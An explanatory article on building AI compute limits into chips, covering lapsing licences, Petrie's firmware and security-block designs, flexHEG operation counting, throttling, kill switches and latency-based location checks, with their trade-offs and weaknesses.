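# Automatic but reversible enforcement of AI compute limits through controls built into chips

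## Compute limits, AI chips and the ways to enforce a limit

Compute is the computing work that goes into training or running an AI model. Engineers usually count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are steps of arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point. A compute limit is a rule that restricts how much of this work someone may do, where, or for what purpose. Governments could enforce such a limit with paperwork, inspections and fines, as they do most rules. Since about 2024, a fairly small group of policy researchers and engineers has worked on building the enforcement into the chips themselves. A chip could run only while it held a current licence, slow down on command, or stop until some authority released it. Automatic but reversible enforcement is a cautious version of this idea, in which the chip acts without waiting for a human, but only in narrow ways that people can later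 undo.

### AI chips and large training runs

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor designed for the arithmetic that AI models require, which is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. The most common kind is the data-centre GPU, which was developed from the graphics processors in gaming computers. Nvidia's H100, which has 80 billion transistors, is the usual example in the literature on chip controls.

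Training a model means repeatedly adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve its outputs. A US executive order of October 2023, revoked in January 2025, required developers to report any training run above 10^26 operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly the peak speed of an H100, would need 10^11 seconds, or more than 3,000 years, to do that many. Ten thousand such chips would need about four months at peak speed, and longer in practice because chips rarely sustain it. The chips also have to exchange partial results constantly, so developers connect them in clusters with very fast links. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give more than 100,000 H100s as an example of what a leading developer uses, and say that the compute used in the largest runs grew more than fourfold a year over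 the preceding decade.

### Why compute is easier to regulate than data or algorithms

Anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm at almost no cost and send it across a border unseen. Chips are physical objects. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, name four properties that make compute a practical target for rules:

- It is detectable, since a large run needs thousands of chips in a big building that draws a lot of power.
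- It is excludable, since a seller can keep a chip from a buyer.
- It is quantifiable, since operations and chips can be counted.
- Its supply chain is concentrated, since a handful of firms dominate the key steps.

Nvidia leads in design, the Taiwanese firm TSMC in fabrication, and the Dutch firm ASML in the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. A rule aimed at high-end AI chips would affect little else. These chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, according to O'Gara and colleagues.

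Regulators care about what a finished model can do, and compute is only an input to that. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, points out that chips and algorithms both improve, so any given dangerous capability needs less hardware over time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) adds several ways around a threshold, such as transferring a large model's abilities into a smaller one or spreading a training run over many sites. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) across continents over ordinary internet connections. Compute limits therefore work fairly well for the largest projects but poorly for small ones, and they become less effective as methods improve.

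### Firmware, signatures and secure boot

Firmware is the low-level software stored on a device that starts it up and operates its circuits. The manufacturer writes the firmware and can update it. Whoever controls a chip's firmware controls much of what the chip does, including how fast it runs.

A digital signature is a short string of data that proves where a message came from. The signer holds a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check that the holder of the private key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since, but they can't use it to forge a new signature.

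In secure boot, a small piece of permanent code checks the signature on the firmware when the chip powers up, and the firmware does not load if the check fails. AI chips already have much of this. According to Ansari, drawing on earlier work at the research organisation RAND, Nvidia fuses keys into the H100 during manufacture. The chip boots only signed firmware and can produce an attestation, a signed report of its identity and of the firmware or settings it is running.

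An operating licence is another signed message of this kind, which allows a particular chip a set amount of use. The cryptography is ordinary, but securing the chip against its owner is harder. Commercial security features mostly protect a device's owner from outsiders, whereas a compute limit may have to hold against an owner who has money, a laboratory and physical access to the chip.

### From reporting to force

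Methods of enforcement differ in how much happens before a person decides anything. The mildest are monitors that only report, and even an excellent monitor can change nothing if no official acts on its reports. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, because they bill for it. Software classifiers can distinguish AI training from other work with 95% accuracy, though Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work. Ansari also finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on compute figures that developers report about themselves, with no independent technical check.

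The next step up is a penalty ordered by a human: a fine, a ban on further chip sales, or the suspension of a cloud account. Cloud suspensions are widely used and work well on the provider's own service, but the customer can move to another provider, and suspensions don't affect chips the offender owns. Human enforcement is also slow. According to the CNAS working paper, a smuggler can set up a shell company in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose it. In one reported case, a smuggler bought 2,400 AI chips through a Malaysian shell company, installed them in a local data centre long enough to fool the inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

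The third way to enforce a limit is to build it into the chip so that it applies automatically, and automatic but reversible enforcement is of this kind. Because the limit is in the hardware, nobody has to find a smuggled chip to stop it. Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) points out that no one can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet. It proposes instead that the chip stop unless it has recently received permission. The chip need not be online for this. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), on the governance of freely downloadable AI models, notes that a chip can check a licence locally and that someone can deliver the renewal by hand.

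The fourth and most extreme step would be autonomous systems with the power to use cyber or physical force against a data centre that broke a limit. Among the plans surveyed in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), the closest is the "Superintelligence Strategy" of Hendrycks and colleagues, in which states deter one another from building destabilising AI by threatening sabotage. Governments make those threats, so even this plan does not hand the decision to a machine. The fourth step goes much further than the third. A chip that halts affects its own circuits and whatever depends on them, while a system that attacks a building or a network acts on someone else's property, and the owner may retaliate.

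### Narrow, reversible, automatic

Automatic but reversible enforcement, as defined here, carries three restrictions, and it helps to keep them apart because each does a different job.

A measure is narrow if it affects only certain chips and certain actions. For example, if a customs officer finds one smuggled chip and has it crushed, that measure is very narrow, but it is neither automatic nor reversible.

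Reversibility limits the damage from a mistake. A response counts as reversible if the chip can return to full use without repair or replacement, even though this does not recover the lost time or undo any harm done in the meantime. For example, if a minister ordered every data centre in a country to power down for a weekend, the order would be reversible because the chips would work as before on Monday. It would not be automatic or targeted, however, because a human gave it and it applied to every data centre.

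"Automatic" refers to which steps need no human. Firmware that burned out every chip in a product line on a fixed date would be automatic, but neither narrow nor reversible.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks how the chip is used. If someone breaks into the enclosure, the device wipes its secret keys. It can optionally also ruin the chip by blowing a large number of microscopic fuses. Blowing the fuses is an automatic and narrow response, but a permanent one. The design therefore keeps the tamper circuit separate from the rest of the device so that nobody can trigger it remotely, which is a sensible precaution.

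In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) and two colleagues at Princeton University simulated a gentler response, restricting a chip's memory resources in several ways while it runs. Cutting a resource to an eighth of its normal level reduced performance by up to 80%. They object to a full shutdown partly because it also stops harmless work on the same chip. But they leave detection to others, so their throttle is automatic only if its trigger is. The trigger could equally be a signed command from a human authority.

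The case for combining the restrictions is that automatic systems will sometimes be wrong, and a wrong response does less harm if it affects few chips and people can undo it. It is harder to judge whether automatic enforcement would still be fast and broad enough to be worth having under those restrictions, and that depends on the details of each design.

### Where the idea came from

When the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls on AI chips in October 2023, it asked for proposals for "hardware-based technical solutions" that could limit the training of large, potentially dangerous models. Chips with such features might be exempt from the export controls. The request prompted two reports within three months.

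On 8 January 2024 the Center for a New American Security published *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers. The report introduced the term "on-chip governance" and proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip from operating unless it had valid, up-to-date firmware and, where a rule required one, a current licence. Aarne, Fist and Withers stressed that companies already use similar mechanisms. Apple uses them to keep unauthorised applications off the iPhone, and Google uses them to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. They estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make the security adequate.

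RAND's working paper *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues, 2024) followed ten days later and described two mechanisms for limiting the use of US-designed chips. One was offline licensing, under which, in Ansari's summary, a chip drops to 1% of its performance when its licence expires. The other restricted fast connections to a fixed set of approved chips, to keep buyers from assembling large clusters. RAND compared the licensing scheme to Intel On Demand, a programme that sold customers access to features already present in their Intel processors. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports, citing Phoronix, that Intel is discontinuing the programme. That weakens the suggestion that buyers will accept such locks, though it is not much evidence on whether the locks work.

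The work then moved from policy towards engineering. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) described a minimal form of offline licensing that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update, possibly within a year, to existing chips with the right security features. The sealed-enclosure design appeared in an interim report that August and in fuller form in 2025, with support from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Its companion volume, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), covers individual components. The second processor, for instance, needs a reliable clock for rules that depend on time and a secure source of random numbers. Petrie's off-switch paper proposes spreading thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip, each able to disable the logic around it, instead of relying on a single guarded processor. Ten thousand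 of these circuits, with about 40,000 transistors each, would take up less than 1% of an H100.

Researchers disagree about how close these controls are to working. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant of their design is feasible, but concede that early versions may have to compromise on security. Although Barnett and colleagues want governments to have the means to halt AI development, in July 2025 they gave hardware-enabled controls their lowest readiness grade, which is for technologies without functional prototypes. Ansari sorted 20 mechanisms by feasibility in April 2026 and classed hardware off-switches as technically plausible but still in need of research and development. The Princeton throttles exist only in simulation. The sceptics have the stronger case for now, because although the designs have become much more detailed since 2024, a detailed design is weak evidence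 of how well a chip would resist an owner determined to bypass its controls.

### The control loop

Every design for this kind of enforcement follows a loop of five steps: measure, compare with a rule, respond, review, restore. For example, a chip might have a licence for 10^21 operations. The chip counts its operations (measure) and checks the total against the licence (compare). At 10^15 operations a second, the allowance lasts a little under twelve days. If no new licence has arrived by then, the chip slows sharply or stops (respond). People then look into why (review). The owner may have broken a rule, or the renewal may have got lost. If they are satisfied, the authoriser, the body whose signature makes a licence valid, signs a new one and the chip returns to full speed (restore).

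These steps run at different speeds. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents already in use, separates a slow loop from a fast one. In the slow loop, a governance body makes a yes-or-no decision (D = 1 or D = 0) and, if yes, signs a licence with a budget β. In the fast loop, the chip meters its own use against β offline. A fixed ceiling Γ in the hardware keeps β ≤ Γ, so even the governance body cannot sign a licence above Γ. The chip can measure, compare and respond within the fast loop. Circuits cannot answer questions about meaning, such as whether a use of the chip did harm, so people decide those in the slow loop.

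The slow loop therefore determines how long a false stop (one imposed on a chip that had broken no rule) lasts. In Ma and Forzani's simulations, a throttled chip settles at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, which is less than a ten-thousandth of a second at a billion cycles a second. Lifting the throttle is presumably about as quick, so the owner of a wrongly throttled chip would spend nearly all of the lost time waiting for someone to review the case and sign.

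## How a chip refuses to run without a current licence

If a chip's allowance runs out before a new licence arrives, the chip stops. This is called a licence lapse. Two designs by James Petrie, a compute governance researcher, rely on it: the 2024 firmware update and the later embedded off-switches, which only new chips could have.

### The firmware design, step by step

In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) looked for the simplest licensing scheme that a manufacturer could release quickly. Each licence is a small signed file that contains a number of clock cycles, the ID of the chip it is for, and a licence number. A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that keeps a chip's circuits in step. Petrie counts cycles instead of arithmetic operations because every AI chip can already track cycles, and cycles correspond closely enough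 to hours of use for a scheme that only turns chips on or off.

The chip then goes through the following steps:

1. **Secure boot.** Besides checking the firmware's signature, the chip compares its version number with a stored minimum that can only go up. Without this second check, called rollback protection, an owner could reinstall old firmware that has a genuine signature but no licensing feature.
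2. **Look for a licence.** The firmware searches the chip's memory for a licence that passes four tests. The device ID must match the chip, the licence number must be higher than any the chip has used before, the allowance must be a sensible figure (not negative, for example), and the signature must match the regulator's public key.
3. **Refuse if there is none.** The chip sends an error message asking for a licence and does no computation until it gets one.
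4. **Run and count down.** If there is a valid licence, the chip records its number as used and adds the allowance to a meter. The meter falls as the clock ticks.
5. **Halt at zero.** The chip stops and goes back to step 2. It resumes if the owner has stored another valid licence.

The device ID prevents an owner from using a licence on more than one chip, and the licence number prevents them from using it more than once on the same chip. In step 4, the chip records the number before it adds the allowance, so an owner who cuts the power between the two actions loses the licence without gaining the allowance.

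The owner of a disconnected data centre can apply for licences by collecting the device IDs and sending them to the regulator, by email if necessary. Petrie thinks the manufacturer could distribute licences from its existing servers but should not decide who gets them, because refusing its own customers could bring it bad publicity.

### What the chip needs to have already

Petrie rates two security features as highly important: firmware verification with rollback protection, and memory that keeps its contents without power and that the owner cannot easily rewrite. This memory stores the device ID and the record of used licences. If an owner could restore it to last week's contents, last week's licence would look unused. Signing the record would not prevent this, since last week's record would also have a genuine signature.

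Nvidia's product brief for the H100 lists secure boot and rollback protection. Rollback protection requires secure memory, so Petrie infers that the H100 has both essential features. The brief does not specify how much of that memory is free. He suggests recording used licences in electronic fuses, tiny links that a chip can change only once, and guesses that tens or hundreds of them may be unused. If each licence uses up one fuse and a chip lasts five years, a chip with 100 spare fuses could accept a new licence only every 18 days on average, and one with 50 only every five weeks. Chips already in use might therefore have too few spare fuses for a regulator to require weekly licences.

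The chip could avoid keeping a record of old licences by generating a random number each time it starts and accepting only a licence signed for that number. But every restart would then require an exchange with the regulator.

Petrie says the firmware design is still vulnerable to physical attack, but he expects such attacks to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably across thousands of chips. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) similarly rate the firmware version low in resistance to tampering, though easy to introduce.

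He estimates that the work would take about three months for a proof of concept and six for a more robust version. He compares licensing with the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia put into some of its graphics cards in 2021, and thinks licensing is probably simpler because the firmware doesn't have to identify what kind of job the chip is doing. His estimates are rough because he made them without access to the details of any chip's architecture.

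### How long a chip keeps running after a refusal

Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 clock cycles. At 1.7 GHz, or 1.7 billion cycles a second, it lasts

10^15 ÷ (1.7 × 10^9) ≈ 588,000 seconds, or about 6.8 days.

If the regulator decides to cut the owner off, nothing happens to the chip at that moment. It continues until it has used the rest of its current licence and any others in storage. Let A be the number of cycles left on the current licence, n the number of stored licences, L the number of cycles in each, and f the clock speed. The running time left is

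T = (A + nL) ÷ f.

A is between 0 and L, so T is between nL/f and (n + 1)L/f. A chip with two of Petrie's example licences in storage would run for another 13.6 to 20.4 days after the regulator's decision.

T measures running time, not calendar time. The example licence has no expiry date, so an owner could store it for a year and then run the chip on it. A regulator that refuses renewals therefore limits how much more work a chip can do, but not when. Petrie calls hoarding licences "stockpiling". He proposes that regulators demand an attestation that the chip has used its earlier licences before they issue more. This keeps the stock small but does not cancel licences the owner already has.

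Whether a week's delay is acceptable depends on the size of the cluster. The training run of 10^26 operations described earlier takes 10,000 chips about 116 days at peak speed and uses 17 of the example licences on each chip. A regulator who discovers a problem halfway through can still stop most of the remaining work. But on 100,000 chips, roughly the size of a leading developer's cluster, the same run takes less than 12 days and uses fewer than two licences per chip. If every chip began with one full licence and one spare, the developer could finish at that speed without a renewal. Real runs are slower, but the same licence still allows far more computing on a larger cluster, so regulators would have to shorten licences as clusters grow.

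### Short licences and long ones

A chip cannot distinguish a renewal that the regulator refused from one that was lost because a cable or the regulator's servers failed. In either case, it runs until its current licence expires. Very short licences would therefore stop a dishonest owner's chips sooner after a refusal, but would also make an honest owner's chips more likely to stop during an outage.

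Spare licences keep a chip running through an outage, but they also let it keep running after the regulator refuses to renew. If the regulator sends a replacement whenever a chip starts on a spare, the chip normally holds n spares and one partly used licence. A chip that runs continuously can then survive an outage of n licence lengths, and can run for at most n + 1 licence lengths after a refusal.

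| Licence length | Spares held | Outage that every chip survives | Longest run after a refusal | Licences per chip per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0 | None | 1 day | 365 |
| 1 day | 3 | 3 days | 4 days | 365 |
| 7 days | 0 | None | 7 days | 52 |
| 7 days | 1 | 7 days | 14 days | 52 |
| 30 days | 0 | None | 30 days | 12 |
| 30 days | 1 | 30 days | 60 days | 12 |

Daily licences with three spares are better on both counts than weekly licences with none. A regulator who wants chips to survive an outage of a given length should issue several short licences instead of one long one, because the difference between the two times is always one licence length. Short licences also waste less when a chip restarts. Petrie's firmware discards the rest of the current licence when the power goes off. The average loss is half a day's use with daily licences and about two weeks' use with monthly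 ones.

The drawback is more frequent renewal. A million chips on daily licences would need about 12 signatures a second, which is not much for a computer. The chip's memory is a tighter constraint, because each chip would use 1,825 daily licences over five years, and a few hundred spare fuses could not record that many. O'Gara and colleagues treat the right size of a licence as an open research question, along with how to check licences across hundreds of thousands of chips.

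But no licence length removes the conflict. If every chip can run for a week without contact, an owner whom the regulator has cut off can also keep using its chips for at least a week. Because each licence is for a particular chip, the regulator can reduce the problem by allowing some owners larger reserves than others. It could let a hospital network hold a month's reserve, for example, and a company under investigation only a day's.

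### Thousands of locks on one chip

The firmware design depends on a few components, and an attacker who defeats the right one has unlocked the chip. Petrie's later design, in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore spreads the lock over thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block works independently of the others and goes through its own licensing cycle:

1. The block generates a random number, which cryptographers call a nonce, and the chip sends it out to the authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
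2. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
3. The block checks the signature and adds the licensed amount to its allowance.
4. The allowance falls by one with each operation that the block authorises. At zero, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work.

Each block controls a small piece of logic that the chip needs. In the simplest example, the block is a switch that sends a packet of data left if the first digit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1. A chip full of switches that no longer route data produces faulty results, so an attacker has to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the logic inside them. Ansari cautions that the blocks are physically exposed across the chip, with no single tamper-proof boundary around them.

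The blocks are small enough to make this affordable. Most of a block is the circuit that checks signatures, and engineers have built such circuits with fewer than 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors a gate, that makes about 36,000 transistors, while the random number generator may need only about 70. Petrie rounds the total up to 40,000. Ten thousand blocks then use

10,000 × 40,000 = 4 × 10^8 transistors,

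which is 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. The design also allows for a mixture of blocks, so that one undiscovered flaw does not unlock the whole chip. Some would use a different kind of cryptography, and others would use none and compare the licence with a long secret stored in the block.

The 128-bit random number prevents an owner from using a licence twice. In the paper's example, a million chips have 10,000 blocks each, and each block's licence is renewed twice a day for five years, which produces about 36 trillion licences. The chance that a new number matches one of them is about 1 in 10^25.

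Security blocks also prevent owners from storing licences for later, because each licence responds to a number that a block has just generated. Owners could still request renewals early and let the allowance build up, unless the authoriser spaces out its approvals. But the allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, which strengthens enforcement but makes the chip less reliable. After a power cut, a chip with the 2024 firmware can start on a stored licence, while a chip with security blocks can do nothing until it reaches the authoriser. For network failures, the paper proposes licences that last for days and emergency routes such as satellite links or hand-carried storage devices. The long licences help only if the power stays on. If a storm takes out both the power and the network, the chips will stay stopped until one of the emergency routes works.

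The number of blocks causes two further difficulties. First, at two renewals a day, a million chips with 10,000 blocks each would need about 230,000 signatures a second, unless designers find a way for one signature to serve many blocks. Second, the redundancy that makes the licence harder to bypass can also disrupt legitimate use. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing to process a renewal, the chance of at least one failure among 10,000 blocks would be about 1%, and a single failed block may be enough to corrupt the chip's results. Retrying would fix a temporary error but not a design flaw. The paper acknowledges that flaws in the blocks could stop legitimate use, and suggests managing the risk with the same methods engineers use for a chip's other standard components.

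Owners who keep their data centres disconnected for security may also reasonably object to sending out the random numbers, because outsiders cannot easily distinguish them from encrypted secrets. The paper estimates that a chip would have to send out about 10 kB, which fits a chip with somewhat under a thousand blocks. A chip with 10,000 blocks would have to send out 160 kB.

Neither of Petrie's papers reports a prototype. The firmware paper gives a control flow and a development estimate, and the security-block paper gives a circuit design and a list of possible attacks. O'Gara and colleagues describe research on hardware licensing for AI as "nascent", despite the large body of work on secure boot. The individual parts are well tested, but that doesn't show that ten thousand of them would work together inside an AI chip.

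A related device is slightly further along in development. In *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, a senior thesis at Princeton University, Forzani (2026) wrote a kill switch in the code that engineers use to specify circuits and verified it on two GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. The switch takes up less than a millionth of a GPU's area and authenticates a trigger in about 1,376 clock cycles, or under a millionth of a second at 1.7 GHz. This supports Petrie's claim that the cryptography can be small. But Forzani's switch works in the opposite way from a licence, because the chip keeps running until it receives an authenticated message to stop.

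### Why both designs rely on lapse

Both designs stop a chip when its licence lapses, because an "off" signal may never reach a stolen chip. A thief could keep chips with a switch like Forzani's running by cutting off communication, but chips that need a licence would eventually stop. The regulator doesn't need to know that the chips are missing, provided that nobody obtains licences for them under false pretences.

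Whether someone should be allowed to use a chip is also decided outside the chip. The firmware only compares ID numbers, checks a signature and subtracts. Neither the firmware nor any AI system has to assess whether a model is dangerous or an owner is lying. This avoids one of the most worrying risks of automatic enforcement, that a machine might misinterpret evidence and penalise someone by mistake.

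Licensing does not guarantee that a person considers each case. Petrie suggests that the regulator's key could sign requests immediately for chips with prior authorisation, and Al Ramiah and colleagues also expect approvals to be automatic in normal conditions. Approvals would have to be automatic at a rate of 12 signatures a second. Officials would decide which owners belong on an approved list, and a server would do the signing. A regulator could even let an AI system decide who stays on the list. The chip would not prevent this, because it checks only the signature.

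The larger problem with licences that lapse is that chips stop by default. When a conventional regulator loses its budget or suffers a cyberattack, the companies it oversees can usually keep running. If an authoriser stops signing licences for any reason, including the loss of its keys, every chip that depends on it will halt once its reserve is gone, whether or not its owner has broken a rule. These false stops would happen even if every chip worked as designed. They would be reversible, since a valid licence restarts an undamaged chip. But they could affect every covered chip within a few days of each other, so the response is narrow only while the authoriser works properly.

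I think this makes letting licences expire a good way to stop stolen or smuggled chips, but less clearly a good way to control chips in facilities whose location and owners are known. Officials can visit a known data centre, so there is much less benefit in chips that stop without receiving a signal, while the risk from a failed authoriser is the same.

### Intel On Demand

Intel's On Demand programme, which RAND compared to offline licensing, is a commercial precedent for these designs. According to TechSpot, Intel announced it in 2021 under another name for its Xeon server processors, which are general-purpose chips, not AI accelerators. Certain models contained extra circuits for jobs such as encryption, compression and moving data, and Intel left these switched off until the customer paid. Tom's Hardware reports that customers could buy a permanent licence or pay according to use.

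The mechanism, which Intel has already built into ordinary commercial chips, has most of the parts that Petrie's firmware needs. Each processor has a protected ID number, and the installer rejects an activation key that contains the wrong one, as the error messages in Lenovo's *Troubleshooting & FAQs* show. Intel (2022) documents counters that record how long the processor has been powered up and how much the customer has used each licensed feature, by default in units of one second. Through attestation, which uses signed reports, another machine can confirm that the hardware is genuine and that the records of licences and use are accurate.

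A Xeon without an On Demand licence still works as a processor and lacks only some optional features, whereas an AI chip without a licence under Petrie's scheme does not work. An attacker may also have more to gain from breaking the lock on AI chips. A customer who broke Intel's lock would gain a few accelerators that Intel was willing to sell anyway, so the lock did not have to withstand a well-funded laboratory. A government or company that broke the lock on 100,000 AI chips might be able to train a model that it could not legally train otherwise.

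Customers disliked Intel On Demand mainly because they felt they were paying twice for the same circuits. A regulator could avoid that complaint by issuing licences free of charge. Reassuring buyers about what happens if the licensor ends its support would be harder. Intel archived the programme's software repository in November 2025 and removed most of the documents from its website, but customers who had never bought an activation still had working servers. If the authoriser for a fleet of AI chips closed down in the same way, the chips would stop running when their last licences expired, unless customers had found another authoriser whose signature the chips would accept.

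## What a chip can measure and what can count as a breach

A licensed chip only has to count its own clock cycles to determine when to stop. But most government compute limits apply to something larger than one chip, such as a training run spread over tens of thousands of them. Whether hardware can enforce those limits automatically depends on what each chip can measure and how the measurements are combined.

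### What each measurement shows

AI chips already contain performance counters, which engineers use to find out why a program runs slowly. These count arithmetic operations, memory accesses and data sent to other chips. But users can reset them, so O'Gara and colleagues argue that a compute limit would need secure meters, which the user could reset only at an authorised event such as a licence renewal.

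| Measure | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Clock cycles | How long the chip has run | How much work it did in each cycle |
| Energy | Roughly how hard the chip worked | What the work was |
| Arithmetic operations | The amount of computing on that chip | Work on other chips, and its purpose |
| Traffic between chips | Whether the chip is working as part of a group | Whether the group is training a model or running one |
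| Location | The region the chip is in | Who is using it, perhaps from abroad |
| Attested software | Which firmware or program the chip loaded | What the user does with it |

Operation counts are the closest match to a limit written in FLOP, but a meter that counted only floating-point operations would miss matrix multiplication done with integers (whole numbers). An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 eight-bit integer operations a second, roughly twice the floating-point rate used in the earlier examples.

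A meter must also keep its total when the power goes off. Memory that can do this is slow and wears out if the chip writes to it too often, so O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the count perhaps once an hour and using a capacitor that holds enough charge to save it again when the power fails. Without the capacitor, an owner could cut the power every 59 minutes and the chip would never record any work.

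Energy use is a cruder measure than an operation count, but it is harder to fake. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, falsifying a chip's power use requires physical modifications, which makes power a good check on other meters. If a chip draws hundreds of watts while its counter shows no operations, the counter is wrong.

Attestation proves where a program came from, but most AI software has many uses. The same unmodified program can train a weather model or a language model. A signature also doesn't guarantee that a measurement is true, because the security module will produce a valid signature on a false report if someone feeds it false readings.

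### Why one chip cannot detect a forbidden training run

Suppose that a law forbids training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and that each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's peak. A hundred days is 8.64 × 10^6 seconds, so each chip performs

4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP,

and the developer needs

10^26 ÷ (3.5 × 10^21) ≈ 29,000 chips.

Suppose a university runs eight of the same chips at the same rate for the same hundred days. Each of its meters also shows 3.5 × 10^21, although the university's total is only 2.8 × 10^22, less than a three-thousandth of the limit. A regulator therefore can't tell from one chip's meter whether the chip is part of a legal run. If the regulator capped every chip at 10^21 operations, both owners' chips would stop after 29 days.

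A chip can establish some breaches from its own records and the signed messages it receives:

- its licence has run out;
- its firmware is older than the minimum version allowed;
- its own meter has passed a set ceiling;
- it is connected to a chip that is not on its approved list.

Determining whether 29,000 chips are working on one model or on hundreds of unrelated jobs requires information from all of them. The regulator holds the records of whether the developer passed a required audit, and can convey the result to the chip only by signing or withholding a licence. The purpose of a computation is even harder to determine. Petrie and colleagues give the example of chips searching a computer system for security flaws, where the computation may be the same whether the user intends to repair the flaws or exploit them.

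### Adding up the counts with flexHEG

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), the sealed-enclosure design by Petrie and colleagues, would let chips combine their counts. In the most developed version, the second processor inside the enclosure, the guarantee processor, sits on the path of data into and out of the chip. This arrangement is called an interlock. Chips in a training run must constantly exchange results, so the interlock can attach a record to everything that leaves and read the record on everything that arrives.

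Each record works like a signed receipt. If three chips contributed X, Y and Z operations to a result, their guarantee processors can combine the receipts into one that states the total, X + Y + Z. They can then turn this into a receipt stating only that the total was below some limit L, which lets the developer prove compliance without revealing the exact figure.

The counting itself, as *Technical Options* describes it, takes four steps:

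1. The operator switches each chip off and on again to clear its memory.
2. The interlock generates a new session ID and sets that session's count to zero. The count rises as the chip works.
3. Whenever the chip sends data, the interlock attaches its whole log, which lists every session that could have contributed to the data and the number of operations for each.
4. The receiving interlock adds any sessions missing from its own log. If a session is already there, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

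The log needs a separate entry for each chip to prevent double counting. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. With a single running total, A would receive 3,000, add its own 2,000 again and get 5,000. With separate entries, the log shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000.

Each entry takes about 28 bytes, so a log for all 29,000 chips in the example would take up only about 0.8 megabytes. When the total passes 10^26 operations, any chip holding the log can halt without human judgement. A false stop is possible because the log counts every operation that *could* have influenced the data. A chip that spent a month on climate simulations and then joined a training run without restarting would add the month's work to the total. The count can also be too low, because a chip that sends no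 data on adds nothing to the other chips' logs. *Technical Options* gives failed attempts at generating reasoning text for training as an example of work the count would miss.

Developers could also try to hide earlier training by stopping a run at 9 × 10^25 operations, exporting the half-trained model, and loading it into a "new" run as ordinary data. *Technical Options* proposes two defences. An auditor could inspect incoming data and sign a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if the data does. Or the interlock could refuse large amounts of outside data until someone has proved that the data existed some months earlier. With a limit of 10^26 operations and a delay of three months, a developer would need ten runs in sequence to reach 10^27, and the nine waits between them would add 27 months.

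Owners can also use the counts to show what they have *not* done. If receipts account for nearly all of a data centre's capacity, too little remains for a secret run. For example, if receipts cover 95% of the work of 100,000 chips, the unexplained 5% equals the work of 5,000 chips, which would need about 19 months to reach 10^26 operations. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, regard this kind of argument as non-trivial for most methods of checking workloads, and expect a limit on large training runs to be difficult to verify.

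An interlock could most easily monitor a chip's slowest data path, the connection that leads to the wider network. On an H100, that connection carries 128 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 over the fast links to neighbouring chips and about 3,000 between the chip and its memory. Companies other than the chip designer could also modify or replace the network card there. But neighbouring chips in a server exchange data without using it, so an interlock on the card would have to treat the server as a single unit.

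All of this is still a sketch, and it assumes that each interlock has a reliable count of the local chip's operations, perhaps from performance counters, program code or power use. An existing flexHEG prototype measures power at high resolution, but counting operations across a cluster would require much more than that.

### Checking where a chip is

Export controls depend on which country a chip is in. GPS is a poor way to find out, because its signals are too weak to get through data centre walls and are easy to fake. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes an alternative based on delay. A landmark server in a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its private key, and the server measures how long the exchange takes.

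Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a thousandth of a second. If the reply takes time t to arrive and c is the speed of light, the chip's distance d from the server cannot be more than half the distance light travels in that time:

d ≤ c × t ÷ 2.

If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from a chip in 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 km, so it can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away. With several servers, each reply time gives a circle around that server, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

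An owner can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make the reply arrive sooner than light allows, so a fast reply proves that the chip is near the server. A slow reply proves very little, because the chip may be in a forbidden country or in the right building with a congested connection. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could assume the worst when replies are slow. That would be reasonable grounds for an inspection, but a chip that halted itself on the same assumption would stop whenever the network was bad enough.

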